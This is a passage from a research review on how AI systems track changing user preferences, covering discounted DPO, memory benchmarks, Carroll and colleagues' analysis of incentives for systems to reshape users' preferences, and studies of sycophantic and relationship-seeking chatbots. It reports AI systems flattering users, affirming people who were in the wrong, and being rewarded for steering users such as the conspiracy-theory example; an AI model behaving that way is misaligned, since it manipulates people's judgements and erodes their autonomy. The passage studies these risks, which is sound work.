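$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}|x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}|x_i)}\right)$$

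An answer from the latest step, $t_i = T-1$, has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. During training, the factor scales down the gradient from each older comparison.

Suppose Kate compares tea with coffee once in each of 100 steps, preferring tea by one point before a switch and coffee by one point after it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted weights add up to about 20. If she switches at step 81, her last 20 answers carry 20% of the weight in ordinary DPO and about 65% with discounting. The table also shows the difference a Bradley-Terry fit would give, compared with the true current difference of 1.00 in favour of coffee.

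| Switch at step | New answers' share, equal weights | New answers' share, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Fitted difference, equal weights | Fitted difference, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% | 0 | 0.84 for coffee |
| 81 | 20% | 65% | 0.57 for tea | 0.27 for coffee |

After the late switch, discounting picks the right drink but badly understates the preference, because old answers still carry a third of the weight. It starts picking the right drink after 14 steps, when the new answers carry more than half the weight. Without discounting, this would take one new answer for every old one.

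The best value of $\gamma$ depends on how much the preference moves. Son and colleagues assume that a list of $d$ numbers, $\theta_t^*$, determines the ideal policy at each step, and that the total movement of this list stays within a variation budget $B_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1}^* - \theta_t^* \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

The budget limits only the total. The preference may use it up in one jump or spread it over every step. The estimation error then has two parts. A learning error comes from having too little data, and grows as the learner forgets faster. A tracking error comes from data about a preference that no longer holds, and grows as the learner forgets more slowly. Son and colleagues balance them by choosing

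$$\gamma = 1 - \left(\frac{B_T}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

If the budget quadruples, $1-\gamma$ doubles and the learner's memory halves. The synthetic test had eight numbers and 100 steps, with the ideal policy turning from one direction to another during the middle third. The total movement was about 3.1, for which the formula gives a $\gamma$ of 0.94. The exact value did not matter much, since accuracy stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window did equally well in the end when it covered only the final, stable third of the data, but did worse when it was long enough to include the turn.

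With this choice of $\gamma$, the expected regret after training on $n$ comparisons is

$$R_T = \tilde{O}\big(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big)$$

Regret here means the gap in expected reward, at time $T$, between the ideal policy and the trained one. Standard regret bounds for fixed rewards shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. To halve the bound, a developer needs four times as much data when preferences are fixed and sixteen times as much when they drift within a given budget $B_T$. The guarantee weakens further if the budget grows with the data. Once $B_T$ grows as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, the bound stops shrinking, so it gives no useful guarantee for a preference that keeps changing at a steady rate.

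This is only an upper bound, so faster learning may be possible. Son and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of fixed but noisy preferences also gave $n^{-1/4}$. Their theorem assumes comparisons from every time step and a budget known in advance. A company with a steady flow of ratings might meet the first condition, but one person who goes on holiday would not, and neither would normally know the budget.

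### Tests on constructed drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b, a small open-weight language model from 2023. They measured how often the trained model ranked the currently preferred response above the other in unseen comparisons. To imitate gradual drift, they used survey questions on global issues that people in different countries answer differently. The first 33 steps used American answers, the last 33 used answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the steps between blended the two. NS-DPO scored above 60%, against about 55% for methods that weight all answers equally. Adding the time step to the prompt, which could in principle have let the model learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

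To simulate a sudden change, they labelled pairs of chatbot responses with one reward model up to a certain step and another after it. The gap between NS-DPO and the fixed-preference methods reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the reward models disagreed on most pairs. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO performed about the same.

A further set of tests switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. There the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the step at which they had made the switch. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives a $\gamma$ of 0.76, which puts more than 99% of the weight on the new labels. A learner in use would not know that step, so these results show what discounting can do once something else has found the change. In a gradual version of the same test, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.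 (The printed formula for the gradual blend runs backwards, from safety to helpfulness, which looks like a misprint.)

The researchers constructed all of this drift, and in a form that suits recency weighting. In every dataset, preferences shifted once from old to new, without wavering or reverting, and every test measured the new preferences just after the data ended. The most recent labels were therefore always the most relevant.

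### What discounting costs when nothing has changed

When preferences are stable, discounting throws away good evidence. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and one answer per step, the estimate of Kate's preferences never becomes more precise than an equally weighted estimate from about 39 answers. For a difference of one point, equal weighting reduces the standard error to 0.23 after 100 answers and 0.07 after 1,000, while with discounting it stays near 0.36.

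Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO matched DPO on data in which preferences did not change, and conclude that using it does no harm when nobody knows whether preferences have drifted. The size of their dataset explains much of this result. It had 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, so discounting left the equivalent of about 3,850, which was still plenty for the task. One person who answers a question a day provides too few comparisons to have any to spare.

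Noisy answers make the problem worse when the options are close. If Kate has a fixed preference for tea of only 0.3 points, she picks it 57% of the time. A learner with $\gamma = 0.95$ would rank coffee above tea about 17% of the time, no matter how long it had learned from her. This error hardly matters for drinks, since Kate barely minds which one she gets, but it would matter a great deal in the kidney choices, where many comparisons were close and the data could not cleanly separate noise from change.

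Seasonal preferences are a harder case because the most relevant answers are old. Say Kate likes hot coffee for 26 weeks of the year and iced tea, equally strongly, for the other 26, and answers one question a week. When the weather turns warm, a learner with $\gamma = 0.95$ has only 21% of its weight on warm-weather answers, compared with about 50% for one that never forgets. The first learner would keep recommending coffee for about nine weeks. Restarting it would also delete what it learned last summer.

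The better remedy is to make the season an input to the score, as $r(\text{drink}, \text{season})$, and fit each season's scores to the answers given in that season. With this score, Kate's preference for iced tea in warm weather never changed. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether language models can tell when a preference that someone still holds applies to the situation. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. In one part, a model sees the same four candidate replies in both situations and has to judge whether its choice should change. The model can't use recency to decide, because the preference is equally current in both situations.

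### Assistants that keep notes

Most personal assistants built on language models store notes or past messages instead of refitting scores for each user. They search this store for whatever resembles the current request and put the results in the prompt. Forgetting then means deciding which notes to delete, overwrite or rank lower. *AlpsBench* (2026) tests this by having an assistant read a new conversation and decide what to retain, add or modify in its memory, then comparing the result with what human annotators would have stored.

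*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared several such policies on 892 facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. A question about an athlete's current team resembles a stored note about their old team as much as one about their new team, since both notes name the athlete. These facts are not preferences, but retrieving current preferences poses the same difficulty. Plain similarity search put an outdated note first for 53% of questions. Taking the two most similar notes and putting the newer one first raised the share of correct top results from 46% to 93%. Scoring notes by a mix of similarity and age, the policy closest to exponential discounting, reached 78%.

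Ranking the right note first did not guarantee an accurate answer, though. Sorting by date leaves the old note in the prompt beside the new one, and one of the two language models Murshed tested answered less accurately with sorted notes than with unsorted ones. Overwriting the old note avoids this, and with exact matching of names it put the current fact first 97% of the time. But the system has to recognise that two notes concern the same thing, and when later notes used short forms, such as a surname alone, the rate fell to 17%. Preferences are probably even harder to match, since a note such as "No caffeine after lunch for me" replaces an old note about coffee without mentioning coffee.

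*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that people imply without stating. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the models tested. When asked directly about simpler changes, where both remarks concern the same attribute, it detected 92% of them. When the question assumed the old state, it corrected the assumption only 30% of the time. Many of the scenarios involve habits and circumstances rather than tastes. Someone with a broken leg may like cycling as much as ever, so an assistant that deleted the preference would have to relearn it once the leg healed.

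The failure often happened when the memory system stored the new remark. In LightMem, one of the systems Chao and colleagues tested, a search at that point found the matching old note in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. They therefore built CUPMem, which checks old notes whenever new information arrives. It looks for notes on the same subject and on related ones, since moving house can also change a commute. It then either keeps each note, marks it as stale, replaces it, or records that the current state is unknown. The last option is useful for preferences, because evidence that Kate no longer likes tea may not show what she likes instead.

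CUPMem running on GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini reading the conversation directly. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old state nor the new one, CUPMem scored 32% and 43% on the two types of conflict, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores without any memory system. The same team designed the method and the benchmark, so the overall improvement needs independent confirmation.

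### How often models act on an outdated preference

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places an old preference and its replacement in a simulated conversation and counts how often the answer follows the old one. That rate depends on the model, the memory and how plainly the user announced the change.

| What the model could use | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 56% | 16% |
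| Similarity search | 59% | 22% |
| MemoryBank | 51% | 23% |
| A-Mem | 65% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 59% | 41% |
| LightMem | 70% | 49% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger of these two models, did worse with every memory system than when it read the whole conversation. Retrieval alone doesn't explain this. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 gave it only the updated preference, but only 26% of the time when Mem0 gave it both the old and updated versions. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy further in each of the four setups that Xiang and colleagues tried.

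HorizonBench is harder because its simulated users mention a life event and leave the model to infer the new preference. On average, the outdated preference accounted for 29.2% of the 25 models' wrong answers, only slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model, chose the outdated preference in about 15% of all its answers to questions about changed preferences. Low accuracy on unchanged preferences shows that the models also struggled to find what users had told them. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models follow preferences less well as conversations get longer and hints get subtler. An error on a long history is therefore not necessarily a failure to update.

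To separate failures to find the relevant conversations from failures to infer the new preference, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, against 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, against 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use a new preference once the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from the event that prompted it. These figures overstate how often an assistant would fail in everyday use, because the questions were ones that five other models had all answered wrongly without the history. The intended answers are also open to some dispute, since most human annotators agreed with the designated new preference on 86.7% of a sample of 60 questions.

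Searching the history did not help. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a new diagnosis shares few words with a later question about how someone likes to receive advice. Mem0 barely changed GPT-4.1's score, which was 19.9% with it and 19.3% without it.

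Assistants also have to remember how people like to be helped, for instance whether to ask before sending a message. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed four simulated users through 99 sessions each, with five changes in these preferences per user. An assistant scored a point only if it chose correctly both before and after a change. Guessing at random would score roughly 20%, if the changed settings resembled the rest. An assistant with no memory scored 11.2%, since one that always behaves the same way cannot be right both times. Three retrieval-based memories scored between 10.8% and 15.0%. An assistant that read a plain text file of notes in full scored 25.4%.

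The file also often led the assistant to apply a work preference in private life, or the reverse. The assistant chose correctly in both contexts less often with the file (14.4%) than with no memory (21.8%). When Li, Chen and colleagues told the assistant the current preference, it chose correctly before and after the change 98.3% of the time, so almost all the difficulty lay in working out from the record what the user now wanted.

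## When the system influences the preferences it learns

Kate's new job changed what she wanted to drink, and her assistant only had to notice the change. But an assistant that talks with her every day can also change her preferences. Suppose it makes good coffee and poor tea, and learns from how satisfied she is with her drinks. It could get better at making tea, or it could remark every morning on how well coffee suits her until she prefers coffee. Both would raise her satisfaction, so training on satisfaction alone does not favour improving the tea over changing her preference. The methods for tracking drift don't help here, because they track a new preference whatever caused it.

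### A decision process with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues relax this in their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

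$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, as before. The model adds $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state. Because this probability depends on the action $a_t$, the system's current action can change how the person judges its later behaviour.

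A person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer from them at that moment. If the method can't separate taste from appetite, Kate has different reward functions when she is hungry and when she is full. A DR-MDP can therefore include temporary shifts, which are not preference changes in the sense used so far.

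To say that a system influenced someone, one needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through, the policy influences the person when

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

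An objective creates an incentive for influence when every policy that maximises it influences the person. The definition doesn't require an intention to influence. A system rewarded only for acting unpredictably might change people by accident, and its objective would still meet the definition. It covers both teaching and deceiving, because it applies whether or not the change is good.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

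In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His two cognitive states evaluate the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered preferences | −100 | +100 |

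Suppose the system maximises reward as Bob feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory earns $-100$ points because the original Bob receives it. Each later one earns 100 points because the altered Bob receives it. Over $H$ steps, constant influence earns $100H - 200$ points and constant inaction earns $10H$.

| Number of steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
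| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob therefore gives the system more total reward than not influencing him when the horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, exceeds two. (Two tables in the paper's appendix imply a lower threshold, which doesn't match its main text or these rewards.) Ten steps of influence are worth −1,000 under Bob's original preferences.

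No policy satisfies both versions of Bob. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the altered Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under every reachable reward function. Someone then has to choose a utility function $U(\xi)$, which scores a whole history $\xi$ of states, actions and cognitive states.

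Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world does not avoid the choice of $U(\xi)$. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any chosen $U(\xi)$, some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies. But their construction stores the full history in the state and gives $U(\xi)$ as the reward at the end, so somebody must choose $U(\xi)$ first.

Adding up the rewards assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the altered Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons, though someone who defends using reward as felt at each moment could argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob also cannot protect himself by objecting more strongly. To block influence over 1,000 steps, he would have to score the first act at about −90,000, and the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response.

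Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which both selves prefer inaction to influence by 5 points. The original self values inaction at 5 points and influence at 0, while the altered self values them at 25 and 20. Yet over ten steps, a system that influences the person on every step but the last collects 185 points, while one that never does so collects 50. The system gains by influencing the person because the altered self scores both options higher. This is a strong argument against the objective, because here it overrides a preference that the person holds before and after the change.

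### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a policy. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the reward that cognitive state $\theta$ assigns to step $t$. Unless the table gives a different rule, the system maximises the expected value of the expression shown.

| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
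| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in retrospect | Influencing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Ignoring later preferences should remove any reason to change them | Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
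| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$ | People should be free to change as they would have without the system | Derek again |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | A ban on influence makes real-time reward safe | A tutor may not awaken a pupil's interest |
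| Myopic reward | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ at each step | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change people | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One cognitive state, $\theta^*$, is the right judge | Someone has to pick $\theta^*$, and picking Derek's ambitious self makes him unhappy |
| ParetoUD | Pareto-efficient policies that no $\theta$ ranks below inaction | Influence is safe when every version of the person approves | Only inaction qualifies for Bob |

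Developers already use objectives close to some of these. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time comes closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. Flattery, a confident tone or the omission of an awkward fact can sway them before they judge. In Bob's case, the final-reward objective is even more permissive of influence than the real-time one. The altered Bob gives 100 points to the act that altered him, whereas the original Bob gives only 10 to inaction, so influencing him scores higher after a single step.

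Learning a reward model once and then optimising it comes closest to optimising initial reward. This risks lock-in, where the system keeps someone in the cognitive state they were in when it learned their preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the best policy under that model is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest on his own, the system would try to steer him back. Updating the reward model later might not help, because Bob would still be in a state where he approves of them. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

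Maximising initial reward can also lead a system to move people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 on every step. A system that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to become a poet and remain one. It would do the same if he scored the life at −10,000, because its objective does not count how he feels later.

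The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. It doesn't help in Derek's case, because without his assistant he would have remained an ambitious man who writes no poetry, and his preferences would still have favoured the push.

The constrained objective protects both Bob and Derek because it allows only policies under which their cognitive states develop as they would have without the system's influence. However, it rules out good influence along with bad. An educational system that led pupils to enjoy mathematics would violate the constraint, even though that change may be its main purpose.

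Privileged reward can work well if its designer picks a good judge. One candidate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. No one can interview such people, so the designer would have to guess their preferences.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It begins with unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the name, which requires that

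$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy as judged by $\theta$ throughout. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one cognitive state without being worse for another.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible future selves disagree about which career is best, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's original preferences rank any exposure to conspiracy theories below inaction, so the system must do nothing. That result seems right for Bob, but ParetoUD also requires inaction whenever a single reachable version of the person objects.

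### How far ahead the system looks

A natural response to Bob's case is to shorten the horizon, since influence didn't pay over one or two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why long horizons are risky under real-time reward. It concerns a finite, deterministic process in which the person has two cognitive states and can never return from the second to the first. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward per step in the long run. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

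$$\bar{r}(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi'} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

The first term is the average reward after the system has changed the person to $\theta_\Delta$, starting from the resulting state of the world $s'_\Delta$. The second is the best average reward the system can achieve without ever changing the person. If the inequality holds, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

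The proof compares a one-off cost with a lasting gain:

1. The system can reach the point of influence in a fixed number of steps, whatever it loses along the way.
2. Since the process is finite and deterministic, its behaviour eventually repeats in a cycle, so the average reward settles down.
3. Spread over a longer and longer horizon, the initial loss per step shrinks towards zero, while the gain per step does not.
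4. There are finitely many policies that avoid influence, so beyond some horizon the influencing policy beats all of them.

By the same reasoning, if influence loses $C$ points at first and gains $g$ points on each later step, it recovers the loss after $C/g$ later steps. For Bob, the first act loses 110 points relative to inaction and each later one gains 90, so two later steps are enough. His case falls outside the theorem because inaction restores his original preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. If each later step gained only 1 point, recovery would take 110 steps, which is far beyond the horizon of a program optimised over single replies but takes less than four months for an assistant optimised over daily conversations.

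The theorem describes optimal policies, which training may not find. Carroll and colleagues say it remains an open empirical question whether today's recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

Shortening the horizon does not remove every incentive, as their clickbait example shows. Suppose a trusting user gets 5 points from a news story and 8 from clickbait, but clickbait disillusions the user, who then gets only 1 point from whatever comes next. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 points and clickbait followed by anything else earns 9. The longer horizon includes the points lost when the user stops trusting the system. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a system with a fixed end date would still serve clickbait on the last step, because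 losing the user's trust then would not lower its score.

A longer horizon can therefore have three effects. It lets the system learn forms of influence that take many steps, gives it more time to benefit from them, and makes it account for their delayed losses. As the horizon grows, the better policy can switch back and forth between influence and inaction. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthened the horizon to eliminate clickbait could also enable a slower strategy, such as encouraging addictive use.

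The horizon a system optimizes over may be hard to identify. A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session appears to optimize only one step ahead, but its prediction includes what the user will watch afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results amounts to policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. Filters and changing audiences may weaken this effect in practice.

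### Do the premises hold?

The analysis assumes that inaction has a clear meaning. For a fitness app, it could mean sending no messages. But a news feed has to show something, and the choice of which feed counts as inaction determines what counts as influence. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as inaction, reasoning that a feed ranked by upvotes would serve news by default, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If the default feed were clickbait, switching to news would count as influence. The problem affects their own two proposals as well as the natural-shifts objective, since all three refer to the inaction policy. Even with a clear baseline, nobody can observe how Kate would have changed without her assistant, because a control group without the system can show only the average difference.

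The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reachable cognitive state and how people move between them. Carroll and colleagues propose learning this from data by collecting feedback from many people in different cognitive states, fitting a reward function to each state, and estimating the transitions from records of people over time. Their method requires that different people can share a cognitive state and change in the same way. The kidney studies suggest that this kind of estimation would be hard. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person disagreed on about a fifth of comparisons, and some of that disagreement was estimation error.

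In the closest earlier attempt, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors learned both the preferences of simulated users and how those preferences changed. They inferred each user's hidden state from the user's history and assumed in advance how a state translates into choices. Carroll and colleagues' later paper lists this work as an implicit use of the natural-shifts objective. This kind of simulation can test whether a method recovers the dynamics that the simulation's designers built in, but it can't establish that real people's preferences follow such dynamics.

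Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because if the eight objectives fail when the designer knows everything about Bob, they won't do better when the designer knows less. That is a fair defence of the negative result, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use ParetoUD. If the designer overlooks a cognitive state, that version of the person loses its veto, and if the designer includes one the person could never reach, it may veto something useful. Since the set of cognitive states includes every state that some policy could bring about, a more persuasive system is also subject to more potential vetoes, including from versions of the person that nobody wants to create.

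The hardest premise to defend is that a formula can judge influence without anyone first saying which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues test it with the example of Diana, who is tired and whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same scores and transitions. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. Any rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong by those people's standards.

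The model leaves out facts that might distinguish the two cases, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. A richer model could include these facts, but someone would still have to decide how much truth and health matter. Diana's case is also open to dispute, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone when she is tired. The example shows that designers need a view about what counts as legitimate change, and that they cannot get this view from the reward functions alone. It doesn't prove that no acceptable system exists. Carroll and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is optimal.

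### Evidence that systems shift people

The argument so far concerns what training could reward. Whether it matters in practice depends on whether training on human preferences produces systems that sway people, and whether such systems change what people want.

*PRISM-X* provides evidence on the first question. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune a small Llama model on the ratings that PRISM participants gave in 2023. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a representation of each individual. The 530 returning participants then talked to both versions, the original model, and a model with a personal profile in its prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred the two fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. The fine-tuned models were wordier and more relationship-seeking,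 and participants favored these traits in their short-term evaluations.

The increase in sycophancy came from an ordinary training method and ordinary ratings. It shows that the system's behaviour and people's approval changed, but not that the models changed anyone's preferences.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 leading models. When a Reddit community had judged that someone was in the wrong in a personal conflict, the models still affirmed that person's actions in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, that compared the effects of sycophantic responses with those of responses that disapproved of the user's actions. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing and read a single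 reply. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

| Outcome, on a 7-point scale | Written conflict, first experiment | Written conflict, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

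The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is the closest of the three to everyday use. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of the letters written after disapproving responses, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic responses. People still rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to return to the model for similar questions.

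These differences show that the two kinds of response led people to different judgements. Because the experiments had no neutral condition, they don't show how far sycophancy moved people from where they would have been without a chatbot. Some of the gap may come from the disapproving responses making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read supposedly neutral responses as approval, which is a practical version of the problem of defining inaction. The experiments also measured people after only a single interaction, so they cannot establish a lasting change. Mostly, people changed their judgement about one conflict, which could affect their choices without altering how much they value the relationship.

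The best evidence on effects over several weeks comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, through humour, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Applying it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, from −1 to +1, produced five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

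The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version of the chatbot each. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

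At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones at about the same rate. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any time.

Attachment followed a different pattern. Averaged over the month, people reported 6.0 points more sadness at the end of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions, and felt 10.3 points more understood. Sadness grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones, while the feeling of being understood declined. People who had used relationship-seeking versions also reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no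 discernible benefit for psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a separation between liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, and wanting, their desire to continue it.

The trial provides limited evidence about attachment. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the rise may reflect the end of the study as much as a steadily growing bond. The trial also compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and the cold ones may have put some people off. The group that had a single conversation is closer to an inaction baseline, though even they had used the system once.

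The results differ in how close they come to showing a preference change:

| Finding | What changed | Evidence of a preference change |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X: fine-tuned models were more sycophantic, and people preferred them | The system's behaviour, and approval of it | None |
| Cheng and colleagues: people felt more in the right and less willing to make repairs | Judgements and intentions after one interaction | Weak, because the effect may fade |
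| Cheng and colleagues: people were more willing to return | Approval of the system | Weak, because they stated an intention after one interaction |
| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial: the warm versions lost most of their advantage | Approval over repeated use | Some, although each person rated only one version |
| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial: people felt sadder when conversations ended | Attachment | Weak, because it is a feeling and not a choice |
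| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial: people intended to seek more AI companionship | Stated demand after weeks of use | The strongest here, although it is not an observed choice |

Together the studies make plausible a harmful cycle in which people reward sycophancy and warmth, training increases both, and the resulting systems change people's judgements and wishes. But the evidence for these steps comes from different systems and different participants. In the experiments on sycophancy and relationship-seeking, the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour, so these experiments do not test whether a system would learn to influence people because doing so raises its reward.

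### Proposals for training and oversight

Kirk and colleagues conclude from the four-week trial that the short-term ratings developers typically train on overestimate how engaging people will later find relationship-seeking behaviour. Developers could address this by collecting ratings after weeks of use, which would capture the loss of appeal that ratings of a first conversation miss. But by then the system would have had weeks to influence the raters, which is also the weakness of the final-reward objective. Developers could at least find out when early and late ratings disagree by comparing them with each other and with ratings from people who used a different version.

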